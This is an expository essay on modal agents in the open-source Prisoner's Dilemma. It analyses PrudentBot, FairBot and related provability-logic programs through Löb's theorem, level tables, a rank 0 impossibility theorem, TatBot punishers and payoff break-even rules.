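| 1 | C | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | false | D | C |
| 3 | D | false | D | C |
| 4 | D | false | D | D |
| 5 | D | false | D | D |

The □□ program still cooperates at levels 2 and 3 because □□Q is true at a level exactly when Q is true at all levels at least two below it. PrudentBot first defects at level 2, so the □□ program first defects at level 4. The real outcome is (D,D).

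LaVictoire and colleagues note that, for any two of the programs they define, PA+n settles the match for some n. The tables show that PA+2 is enough for PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot, whereas this match requires PA+4.

FairBot does better here. If PA proves that FairBot and the □□ program both cooperate, it also proves that FairBot's cooperation is provable, which meets both programs' conditions for cooperating. By Löb's theorem, PA can then prove that they do cooperate. In the table of levels, both columns contain only C.

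The □□ program's problem also affects a more ordinary program, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent, which is again the sentence □□⊥, so PrudentBot defects against it. Two FairBots with different axioms still cooperate with each other, so adding this one true axiom to FairBot loses PrudentBot's cooperation but not the standard FairBot's.

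| Opponent | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| □□ program | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot that searches in PA+1 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against each unconditional cooperator and one point less against each conditional cooperator whose condition PA+1 cannot verify. Arbital states that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, but the last two rows show that it does not in the usual game-theoretic sense, which requires scoring at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

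PrudentBot rejects programs such as the □□ program even though they are as unexploitable as FairBot. Proving that the □□ program is unexploitable would require proving that it doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. According to another comment in the same discussion, PA+1 can't prove this, so it can't prove that the program is unexploitable either.

### Running the test in a stronger system

A stronger system for the DefectBot test recovers these lost points. Suppose PrudentBot runs that test in PA+2 and leaves the cooperation test in PA. Its rule becomes

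P ↔ □Q ∧ □(¬□□⊥ → ¬R).

Proving that the □□ program defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. PA+2 has this assumption as an axiom, so the □□ program passes the stronger version's DefectBot test. The stronger version therefore cooperates with the □□ program if and only if PA proves that the □□ program cooperates with it. The □□ program cooperates if PA proves that the stronger version's cooperation is provable. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

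In the table, a test in PA+2 skips levels 0 and 1. The first two columns of moves concern the □□ program, and the last shows the match with CooperateBot for comparison.

| Level | □□ program against DefectBot | Stronger version against □□ program | Stronger version against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | D |
| 4 | D | C | D |

The □□ program plays C at every level in return, so the outcome is (C,C). The change does not help CooperateBot. It cooperates with DefectBot at every level, so skipping more levels only delays the test's failure, here from level 2 to level 3. The outcome is still (D,C).

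The stronger system also does not make PrudentBot exploitable, because its protection comes from the cooperation test, which still runs in PA. Even a DefectBot test in an unsound system could not lead to (C,D), where PrudentBot would earn 0 points. Such a system might "prove" that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot would then cooperate with CooperateBot and earn 2 points instead of 3.

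More generally, a program with k nested boxes cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 to k−1 and defects from level k on, so a DefectBot test in PA+n accepts it if k is at most n. Barasz and colleagues remark that with a much higher PA+n, PrudentBot could cooperate with more programs and be just as safe. No single n is high enough to accept all of these programs. A test in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, would accept them all, because the theory proves the consistency of every PA+n. But PrudentBot's rule would then no longer be a formula about provability in PA, so the tables would not apply to it.

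Raising the system for the cooperation test is another matter. Consider several versions of PrudentBot that differ only in the systems they use.

| First version: cooperation test, DefectBot test | Second version: cooperation test, DefectBot test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PA, PA+1 | PA, PA+100 | (C,C) |
| PA, PA+1 | PA+1, PA+2 | (D,D) |
| PA, PA+100 | PA+99, PA+1000 | (C,C) |

A version of PrudentBot whose cooperation test runs in PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot if PA+1 is inconsistent. An opponent can rule this out only if its own DefectBot test runs in a system that proves PA+1 consistent, and the standard PrudentBot's does not. In general, two versions cooperate if and only if each one's DefectBot test runs in a strictly stronger system than the other's cooperation test. The PA-only variant fails this condition against a copy of itself. A player who wants as many partners as possible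 should therefore keep the cooperation test in PA, where other programs can most easily verify its results, and run the DefectBot test in PA+n for some large n.

For some opponents, however, a cooperation test in PA is too weak. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such programs called WaitFairBot, with one member for each whole number K. The simplest, with K = 0, cooperates if and only if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA is consistent, so the consistency condition doesn't change what the program does, but it prevents PA from ever proving that the program cooperates with anyone. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore both defect against it, whatever system PrudentBot uses for its DefectBot test. A cooperation test in PA+1 would solve the problem for K = 0, but a program that used it would lose the standard PrudentBot's cooperation. In general, WaitFairBot defects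 at levels 0 to K. At each higher level, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K up to the one just below.

Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They only hint at the proof, but its main idea is that WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot against every opponent up to level K. A modal agent's move at a level depends only on what happens at lower levels, so up to level K the agent plays against WaitFairBot exactly as it plays against DefectBot. If K is large, the agent has settled on defection by level K. WaitFairBot's condition for cooperating therefore fails at level K+1 and at every later level. Stronger axioms can raise the K required but cannot prevent the failure, because any modal agent that eventually defects against DefectBot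 does so from some definite level, and there is a WaitFairBot that waits longer.

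## Why a program must ask about a third party

PrudentBot decides how to treat an opponent partly by checking how that opponent plays against DefectBot, a program that isn't in the match. Barasz and colleagues say that building such outside programs into the definition "feels a bit clunky", and they ask whether a carefully constructed program could do just as well without them. They prove in Theorem 4.10 that no modal agent can.

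The theorem concerns agents of rank 0. A modal agent X has rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, and a formula φ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

Every mention of a move in φ must appear inside a box. An agent of rank 0 has no Y's, so its rule is φ(Q), where Q is the statement that the opponent cooperates with it. For FairBot, φ(Q) is □Q.

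Some rules also mention the program's own move P, as Slepnev's P ↔ □(P ↔ Q) does. Barasz and colleagues prove that every such rule is equivalent to one that mentions only the opponent's moves. A program therefore can't get above rank 0 by reasoning about itself.

One reader of the 2013 draft asked why ranks were needed, since self-reference would let two programs test their opponents against each other. The answer in the thread was that ranks make it decidable whether a given agent is modal.

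### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 4.10, if X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. Any X that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot meets the second condition, because FairBot cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with it.

1. CooperateBot provably cooperates, so X cooperates with it if and only if φ(⊤) holds, where ⊤ is any provable sentence.
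2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □A. X's rule against FairBot is therefore A ↔ φ(□A).
3. PA proves A by assumption, so it also proves □A.
4. Since □A and ⊤ are both provable, PA proves that φ(□A) and φ(⊤) are equivalent.
5. So A is equivalent to "X cooperates with CooperateBot". PA proves A, and therefore proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

A provable sentence is true in every row of a table of levels. If A is provable, FairBot's column contains only C, like CooperateBot's. X computes each move from the opponent's moves in the rows above, which are the same in both matches, so X plays the same way against both. FairBot and CooperateBot differ in how they treat other programs, which X does not check.

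The same argument covers many opponents besides FairBot. A boxed sentence can switch only from true to false as the levels rise. If a program's rule requires only that certain proofs exist, and the program actually cooperates, then it cooperates at every level and looks just like CooperateBot. This applies to PrudentBot, to the □□ program and to a FairBot that searches in PA+n for any n. A rank 0 agent that exploits CooperateBot can't reach mutual cooperation with any of them.

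The theorem depends on the restriction to modal agents. A program that defects if its opponent's text is exactly CooperateBot's, and otherwise applies FairBot's test, earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot without asking about a third party. But it would cooperate with a CooperateBot that contained one extra comment, so it has the same weakness as the copy-matching program. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, and they cannot earn both scores without asking about a third party.

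### Two proposals from 2013

In the comments on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, a reader suggested two alternatives to PrudentBot that consider only the match being played.

The contradiction-checking bot first looks for a contradiction in PA and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it cooperates if PA proves that both players will make the same move, and defects if not. Its rule is

P ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □(P ↔ Q).

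This is Slepnev's program with an extra check in front. The check looks pointless, since PA is consistent and the search for a contradiction will never succeed. But Slepnev's program cooperates with CooperateBot, by Löb's theorem, and with the check in place the theorem yields defection instead:

1. Suppose PA proves that the bot defects against CooperateBot.
2. If PA is inconsistent, the bot finds a contradiction and defects.
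3. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that the two moves are the same, because that would amount to a proof that the bot cooperates. The bot finds no such proof and defects.
4. So if the bot's defection is provable, the bot defects. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it defects.

ADTBot, whose name appears to refer to ambient decision theory, asks whether its own cooperation is needed. It cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and does not prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". Its rule is

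P ↔ □(P → Q) ∧ ¬□(¬P → Q).

CooperateBot cooperates whatever happens, so the unwanted sentence is provable and ADTBot defects.

The reader correctly calculated that both bots are unexploitable, cooperate with their own copies, and defect against CooperateBot. But another commenter pointed out that both have rank 0, so FairBot has to defect against them.

| Level | Contradiction-checking bot | FairBot | ADTBot | FairBot |
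|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | D |
| 3 | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | D | D | D |

Both matches end in (D,D). At level 2, ADTBot cooperates but FairBot defects. At that level, it is no longer provable that FairBot would cooperate with a defector, and it is not yet refuted that FairBot would return cooperation. From level 3 on, ADTBot always defects.

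At level 0, every proof search succeeds. Each bot cooperates only if some search fails, so both defect at level 0. PA can't prove a sentence that is false at level 0, so it can't prove that either bot cooperates with anyone. FairBot therefore never finds the proof it needs to cooperate with them.

A comment in the same thread states the general principle that the only move PA can prove a modal agent will make is the one the agent would make if PA were inconsistent, because PA can never prove that a proof search in PA fails. That move is the same against every opponent. The thread illustrates this with UnfairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent gets both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, because PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot.

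### Is FairBot to blame?

The person who proposed the two designs accepted the result but not the criticism. If FairBot's axioms were inconsistent, it would prove everything and cooperate with everyone. It would then be a CooperateBot, and the rational move would be to defect against it. ADTBot does defect in that case. FairBot can't rule this case out, so it defects against ADTBot. On this view, FairBot "unfairly punishes you for defecting against inconsistent FairBots".

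This accurately describes the table, since level 0 is the inconsistent case and ADTBot loses FairBot's cooperation by defecting there. But given the payoffs, it seems a weak defence of ADTBot. Because PA is consistent, ADTBot never gets the extra point from an inconsistent FairBot, while it does lose the point against the real one. PrudentBot makes the opposite trade by cooperating with CooperateBot at levels 0 and 1, which does not reduce its payoff in the real outcome.

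Another participant replied that a good decision theory "had better achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot", but offered this only as a strong intuition, and someone else asked why. FairBot is in equilibrium with any unexploitable program that cooperates with it, but infinitely many other pairs of programs reach the same payoffs without FairBot, so equilibrium alone doesn't single it out. This is a fair objection to the claim that rationality requires cooperating with FairBot. A player choosing a program to submit has a more practical reason to want that cooperation, because FairBot is short and obvious, and other people are likely to submit it.

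The two bots also have a weakness that doesn't involve FairBot. A commenter observed that two copies of the contradiction-checking bot stop cooperating if their limits on proof length differ slightly. To cooperate, one copy would need a fairly short proof that the other had found no contradiction, and a bounded version of Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. ADTBot has a similar problem.

Different axioms have the same effect. Suppose one contradiction-checking bot works in PA and another in PA+1. Both defect at level 0. At level 1 the bot in PA cooperates, but the other bot defects because PA+1 still counts as inconsistent there. Because their moves differ at level 1, neither bot can ever prove that the moves are the same, and the outcome is (D,D). Two FairBots with these axioms would cooperate.

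### A weak search followed by a strong one

A later design, called the two-system bot here, tries to detect unconditional cooperators by how easily their cooperation can be proved. It uses a weak system and a strong one, such as PA and PA+1. If the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, the bot defects. If only the strong system proves it, the bot cooperates, and if neither does, it defects. With PA and PA+1 the rule is

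P ↔ ¬□Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q).

A bot could defect when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate when only PA+1 (PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent) proves this. CooperateBot's cooperation has a trivial proof in PA, so the bot defects and earns 3. A copy of the bot cooperates only if its own search for a proof in PA fails. PA can't prove that the search fails, but PA+1 can, so two copies cooperate.

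The rule still has rank 0, and the match with FairBot ends in (D,D). Giving FairBot stronger axioms, in the hope that it could prove that the bot's weak search fails, doesn't help. A FairBot that cooperates has found a proof, and even a very weak system can confirm this by checking the proof line by line. So the weak search would succeed against any FairBot that cooperated, whatever its axioms, and the bot would defect.

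The design also fails to cooperate with some variants of itself. If one version uses PA as its weak system and another uses PA+1, the second can prove in PA+1 that the first cooperates, so it treats the first as a CooperateBot and defects. When all the systems come from the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, two versions cooperate only if they use the same weak system.

A program can avoid asking about a third party if its weak and strong searches use the same axioms and differ only in the length of proof they allow. A reader proposed such a program in the comments on the announcement. It first looks for a short proof that it can exploit its opponent, then applies FairBot's test. A participant in the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?* later asked whether a version with a limit of 1,000 symbols counts as rank 0. That version isn't a modal agent, because a box means only that a proof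 of some length exists.

The difference matters because PA can determine whether a search of limited length fails by checking every text up to the limit. Against FairBot, the short search finds nothing, and PA can prove this. The program's only remaining step is FairBot's test, so Löb's theorem gives (C,C). If the limit is long enough for the program to prove that it exploits CooperateBot, it also earns 3 points against CooperateBot.

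The drawback is that opponents must search for long proofs. The announcement's author replied that a proof that no proof shorter than N exists must itself have length at least N. The program therefore can't cooperate with an opponent that stops searching at length N. The reader guessed that the true figure would grow more like 2^N, since the opponent would have to rule out so many candidate proofs. PrudentBot doesn't require such a proof of failure in its own match, which is the practical advantage of using DefectBot.

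### SharkBot and the designs based on Payor's condition

The idea of doing without a third party came up again in March 2026, in the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. A commenter called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and argued that the real question is whether the opponent would defect against the player if the player defected. SharkBot is meant to test this directly.

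Its rule uses the diamond ◇X, short for ¬□¬X, which means that PA does not refute X. In a table, ◇X is true at a level if X is true at some lower level, so at level 0 it is false for every X. SharkBot's rule is

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ◇(Q → ◇P).

The part before ∧ is Payor's condition, "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". The part after it is equivalent to ◇(□¬P → ¬Q), which means that PA does not rule out "if my defection is provable, my opponent defects". The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

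The theorem shows that these claims can't all be true. SharkBot has rank 0, so if it defects against CooperateBot, it can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. The table shows what happens instead, with SharkBot's move first in each pair.

| Level | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
| 1 | (D,C) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| 2 | (D,C) | (C,D) | (D,D) |
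| 3 | (D,C) | (C,D) | (D,D) |

SharkBot exploits CooperateBot, but it defects against its own copy, and FairBot exploits it. Against FairBot, Q is the sentence □P, so Payor's condition is "if my cooperation is provable, then it is provable", which is trivially satisfied. The diamond condition holds from level 2 onward because FairBot defects at level 1, so SharkBot cooperates from that level on. But SharkBot defects at levels 0 and 1, so PA can't prove that it cooperates, and FairBot defects. PrudentBot exploits SharkBot in the same way.

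Payor's condition alone protects a program because whenever the program cooperates, its cooperation is provable. Adding the diamond removes this guarantee. SharkBot ends up relying on a promise that is conditional on its cooperation being provable, even though it isn't.

Another commenter preferred SharkBot because it fails more gracefully, cooperating if it runs out of time while checking whether it could get away with defecting. This may be attractive among programs that make mistakes. But FairBot can't verify cooperation that results from a failed search, so FairBot defects and SharkBot gets the sucker's payoff.

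The post's own author suggested a Payor-style PrudentBot that replaces the diamond by a box:

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q).

One possible program cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate given a proof that the program cooperates, and would defect given a proof that the program defects. This program exploits CooperateBot, but it ends up in mutual defection with both FairBot and its own copy. At level 0 everything is provable, including that the program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates there even though the program's defection is also provable. The requirement that the opponent defect given a proof of the program's defection therefore fails at every later level.

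Suppose we supply the missing consistency assumption by running the added condition in PA+1, as PrudentBot does with its DefectBot test:

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → (□¬P → ¬Q)).

Now the program cooperates with FairBot and with its copy, but also with CooperateBot. Against CooperateBot, the program cooperates at level 0, so its defection is not provable from level 1 onward, and "if my defection is provable, my opponent defects" is true simply because its "if" part is false. The earlier version exploited CooperateBot but lost FairBot's cooperation, so both versions obey the theorem.

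| Points earned | against CooperateBot | against FairBot | against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contradiction-checking bot | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ADTBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-system bot | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SharkBot | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Payor-style PrudentBot, PA only | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Payor-style PrudentBot with PA+1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 |

### Masquerade

Consulting a third party is necessary but not sufficient. LaVictoire's Masquerade, which came before PrudentBot, consults two and still fails to cooperate with FairBot.

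Masquerade treats DefectBot and FairBot as masks. It works out how each mask would do against the opponent and picks the one that does better. It then checks whether the opponent will treat Masquerade as it treats the mask. If so, Masquerade makes the mask's move, and if not, it defects. Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask earns 3 points and the FairBot mask earns 2, so Masquerade defects and earns 3.

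Against FairBot, the FairBot mask earns 2 and the DefectBot mask only 1, so Masquerade should cooperate. But if PA were inconsistent, Masquerade would also find a proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The DefectBot mask would then appear to earn 3, and Masquerade would defect. PA can't rule out this case, called level 0, so it can't prove that Masquerade cooperates, and FairBot defects.

It does cooperate with a more elaborate FairBot that searches for proofs of its opponent's cooperation or defection in PA, then in PA+1, and so on. Barasz and colleagues say they found nothing better than Masquerade until they had software to work out matches.

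PrudentBot avoids the problem because both of its conditions require a proof to exist, not a proof search to fail. It cooperates with everyone at level 0, so PA can still prove that it cooperates where cooperation is warranted.

A commenter suggested generalizing the idea behind Masquerade by searching through every program that the opponent cooperates with and imitating the most profitable one. But according to the reply, the opponent need not treat the imitator as it treats the original, and the more programs the imitator considers, the stronger the system the opponent needs to predict it.

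### Is DefectBot an arbitrary choice?

The theorem implies that PrudentBot must ask about some third party, but not that the third party must be DefectBot. Its proof does rule out any third party Y that provably (in PA) cooperates with FairBot. FairBot provably cooperates with such a Y, and so does CooperateBot, so asking how they act toward Y can't distinguish them.

This rules out CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot as test cases. Barasz and colleagues describe a program, JustBot, that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Using FairBot as the third party doesn't let JustBot exploit unconditional cooperators, because CooperateBot provably cooperates with FairBot and JustBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot.

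Several other programs could replace DefectBot as the third party. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against the contradiction-checking bot, so a PrudentBot that used this bot would still exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot and a copy of itself. Another candidate is the program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. This program always defects, but PA can't prove that it does, so proving that FairBot defects against it would require PA+2. The complaint is therefore partly justified, because DefectBot is only the simplest of several choices.

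DefectBot is nevertheless a good choice. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* notes that an opponent in this game responds to what it can prove about a move, not to the move itself. A rank 0 opponent treats every program that provably defects against it in the same way, because the column it sees contains only D. Its match with DefectBot therefore shows how it would treat PrudentBot if PrudentBot's defection were provable. This is close to what SharkBot's designer wanted to know, but SharkBot looks for the answer in its own match, where its actual moves interfere with the hypothetical ones. PrudentBot avoids this interference by using a match in which the defection is real.

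The two-system bot's designer had a different worry, that an opponent shown DefectBot's code instead of PrudentBot's might notice something was wrong and behave unusually. A commenter answered that the formal model includes nothing like this. PrudentBot proves a statement about what the opponent's code returns when the input is DefectBot, without staging a match and swapping the players.

The test goes wrong when an opponent singles out DefectBot. For example, a program might defect if its opponent's text is DefectBot's and cooperate with everyone else. PrudentBot could earn 3 by defecting against this program, which would still cooperate. But the program passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 2.

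One commenter who agreed that DefectBot looked like a hack suggested asking instead whether the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot". That would remove the named third party but make this error more common, because an otherwise unconditional cooperator could pass by defecting against just one program, however obscure. The new condition also refers to all programs at once, which a modal formula can't do. Barasz and colleagues list agents with such conditions among their open problems.

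## Opponents that punish defection against CooperateBot

PrudentBot earns an extra point by defecting against CooperateBot, but an opponent that reads PrudentBot's source code can predict this and defect against PrudentBot in response. A reader of LaVictoire's 2013 announcement described a family of such opponents, called PsTitTatBot for "pseudo tit-for-tat". In repeated games, tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move. A single game has no previous move, so these programs simulate one.

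Each program in the family has a number, called its depth here to avoid confusion with the levels in the tables, and the name is shortened to TatBot. TatBot 0 is CooperateBot. TatBot 1 simulates its opponent playing against TatBot 0 and makes the same move as the opponent did there. In general, for N greater than 0,

TatBot N (X) = X (TatBot N−1).

TatBot 1 therefore cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

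FairBot does well against the whole family:

1. FairBot provably cooperates with TatBot 0.
2. TatBot 1 copies that move, so PA proves that TatBot 1 cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
3. TatBot 2 copies FairBot's move from line 2, so PA proves that it cooperates too, and FairBot cooperates again.

The same step works at every later depth. For PrudentBot, the chain starts with a defection:

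1. PrudentBot defects against TatBot 0 and earns 3.
2. TatBot 1 copies that move and defects. PA is sound, so it has no proof that TatBot 1 cooperates, and PrudentBot defects.
3. TatBot 2 copies PrudentBot's move from line 2 and defects, and so does PrudentBot.

| Opponent | FairBot's match | FairBot earns | PrudentBot's match | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TatBot 0 (CooperateBot) | (C,C) | 2 | (D,C) | 3 |
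| TatBot 1 | (C,C) | 2 | (D,D) | 1 |
| TatBot 2 | (C,C) | 2 | (D,D) | 1 |
| TatBot N, for any larger N | (C,C) | 2 | (D,D) | 1 |

TatBot 1 passes the DefectBot test because it copies DefectBot's defection, and every deeper TatBot passes too, so the test does not cause the failures in the matches after the first. PrudentBot would cooperate with TatBot 1 if it could prove that TatBot 1 cooperates.

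The table of levels shows the first defection moving up the chain.

| Level | PrudentBot against TatBot 0 | PrudentBot against TatBot 1 | PrudentBot against TatBot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C |
| 4 | D | D | D |

TatBot 1's column is the same as PrudentBot's column against TatBot 0, and so on. Each increase in depth delays PrudentBot's defection by one level, so proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2 against TatBot 0, PA+3 against TatBot 1 and PA+4 against TatBot 2.

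### Why no unexploitable program escapes

A more intelligent program can do better than PrudentBot, as the reader who proposed the family thought, but only if it sometimes accepts the sucker's payoff. Suppose a program X is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot. TatBot 1 copies the defection, so X must defect against TatBot 1 to avoid being exploited. TatBot 2 then defects, so X must defect against it too, and the same reasoning applies at every depth. Every unexploitable program that exploits CooperateBot therefore ends up in mutual defection with all the other TatBots.

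A program that defects against TatBot 0 and cooperates with the deep TatBots has to switch from D to C at some depth. There, its opponent copies the last defection, and the program gets 0. The reader saw this loss and thought that mutual cooperation at all higher depths should make up for it.

Other commenters suggested ways to do it, such as defecting against CooperateBot and cooperating with every other TatBot, or cooperating only at odd depths. The original reader also considered cooperating up to some large depth, such as 999, and defecting at 1,000, believing that TatBot 1,000 is a likely opponent. Here are the points each plan earns against TatBots 0 to 5, with the last plan scaled down to fit.

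| Program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Defects only at depth 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Cooperates only at odd depths | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Defects only at depth 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

All three plans beat PrudentBot here, but the one with the highest total depends on knowing which TatBot is the last in the family. If TatBot 6 is also among the opponents, it copies the defection at depth 5 and the program gets 0.

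The reader also gave a more general argument for cooperating with deep TatBots. A program facing TatBot 630 may be inside a simulation run by TatBot 631, in which case its move decides what TatBot 631 will do in a real match. PrudentBot's rule doesn't account for this possibility, because it depends only on the opponent's moves against PrudentBot and DefectBot.

### The break-even rule

Whether the extra point is worth having depends on how often each kind of opponent turns up. Suppose that a share c of the likely opponents are CooperateBots and a share t are punishers, meaning TatBots of depth 1 or more, and that FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same against everyone else. Against a CooperateBot, PrudentBot earns T where FairBot earns R. Against a punisher, PrudentBot earns P where FairBot earns R. PrudentBot's average advantage per match is

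c(T − R) − t(R − P),

and it beats FairBot when c(T − R) is greater than t(R − P). The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear because neither program ever receives it. Opponents like the □□ program, which cooperate with FairBot but not with PrudentBot, also count towards t.

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, T − R and R − P both equal 1, so PrudentBot wins if CooperateBots outnumber punishers. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Robert Axelrod used in his tournaments of the repeated game, give the same threshold because both differences are 2. The threshold changes when the two differences are unequal. In the comments on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, which reports on a 2013 contest between open-source programs, a participant recalls a game with payoffs of 100, 50, 25 and 0. In that game, T − R is 50 and R − P is 25, so PrudentBot wins if there is more than one CooperateBot for every two punishers.

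The last two columns below give PrudentBot's total advantage over FairBot against 100 opponents.

| CooperateBots | Punishers | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | Payoffs 100, 50, 25, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | +4 | +350 |
| 6 | 10 | −4 | +50 |
| 4 | 10 | −6 | −50 |

Different payoffs can also shift the threshold far in FairBot's favour. If the payoffs were 11, 10, 1 and 0, mutual defection would score nine points less than mutual cooperation, while exploiting a cooperator would score only one point more. PrudentBot would then need more than nine CooperateBots for every punisher to outscore FairBot.

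One commenter illustrated the general problem with two kinds of agent. BabyBear can play any strategy, and MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. Whether you should exploit a particular BabyBear depends on how many MamaBears it has, which the commenter called an empirical question.

The reader who invented the TatBot family suggested studying a game in which one player chooses which TatBot to play and the other submits any program, and reported that some of its equilibria involve complete mutual cooperation. In one such equilibrium, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the TatBot player picks depth 0 with probability 1/2, depth 1 with probability 1/4, depth 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, and the other player submits FairBot. Both always earn 2.

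The TatBot player can't gain by changing the probabilities, because FairBot cooperates at every depth. If the other player switches to a program that starts defecting at some depth, it gains one point there. If it keeps defecting, it loses one point at every later depth, and those depths together are as likely as the one where it gained. If it goes back to cooperating at the next depth, it loses two points there, and that depth is half as likely. The gain and loss cancel in both cases, and also if it waits longer before going back. PrudentBot would also average 2 against this mixture, since half of the opponents are CooperateBots and half are punishers.

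### TrollBot and WaitFairBot

An opponent can punish PrudentBot without favouring FairBot. One example from Barasz and colleagues is TrollBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them. They defect in return, and each earns 1. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot because it cooperates with DefectBot. Since FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same against TrollBot, a player choosing between them can ignore it, however common it is.

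WaitFairBot, which delays its cooperation, doesn't punish defection against CooperateBot, and the two programs also get the same result against it. Both end in mutual defection, however long WaitFairBot waits, because they use the same cooperation test in PA. The point they lose is unrelated to the DefectBot test.

TatBot 1 treats the two programs differently because its move depends on a match that they play differently. Barasz and colleagues state that, more generally, if two modal agents ever make different moves against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Such an opponent only has to cooperate with agents that make one of those moves and defect against agents that make the other, so no modal agent, including PrudentBot, can be the best choice against every opponent.

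An opponent can also reward the exploitation of CooperateBot. Before the 2013 tournament, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but then submitted one that defects only against those programs. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the submitted program would defect against FairBot, which would earn 1. It would cooperate with PrudentBot, but PA can't prove this, because the proof would have to show that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which requires PA+2. PrudentBot would therefore defect and earn 3. If a share b of opponents behave this way, they add b(T − P) to PrudentBot's side of the break-even rule, or two points per such opponent with the usual payoffs.

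### Which opponents to expect

LaVictoire welcomed the TatBots as a good example of opponents that punish a program "for playing correctly against other agents". But he was content to defect against all of them unless he expected the ones above depth 0 to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought occurred naturally. For the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, his condition is exactly the break-even rule.

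He expected so many CooperateBots because, as he argued in the announcement, nothing in the world marks which things are players in a game, and anything that acts the same way whatever you are about to do is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. He didn't want programs to make "concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them". A TatBot, by contrast, has to work out how you would treat some third program, which a rock seems unlikely to do by accident.

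Barasz and colleagues make the broader claim that PrudentBot is "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. They expect some agents whose moves don't depend on any prediction, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and others whose moves depend on predictions in a meaningful way, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They don't expect TrollBot to arise naturally, or JustBot, which cooperates only with agents that cooperate with FairBot. They leave open whether this reasoning can be made formal.

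This argument seems sound for rocks but much weaker for programs that people write. TatBot 1 is about the simplest program whose move depends on its opponent. It runs the opponent against a CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. The organizer of the 2013 tournament included it in the rules as an example of a correct entry.

One participant urged the others to submit MimicBots, which are TatBots with a randomly chosen depth of 3 or more. Any two MimicBots would cooperate with each other. To exploit a TatBot of depth N, an opponent has to defect at depth N and cooperate at depth N−1, so its author must guess N in advance. The participant accepted that MimicBots would give up a point against CooperateBot, but doubted that anyone was "mad enough" to submit a CooperateBot.

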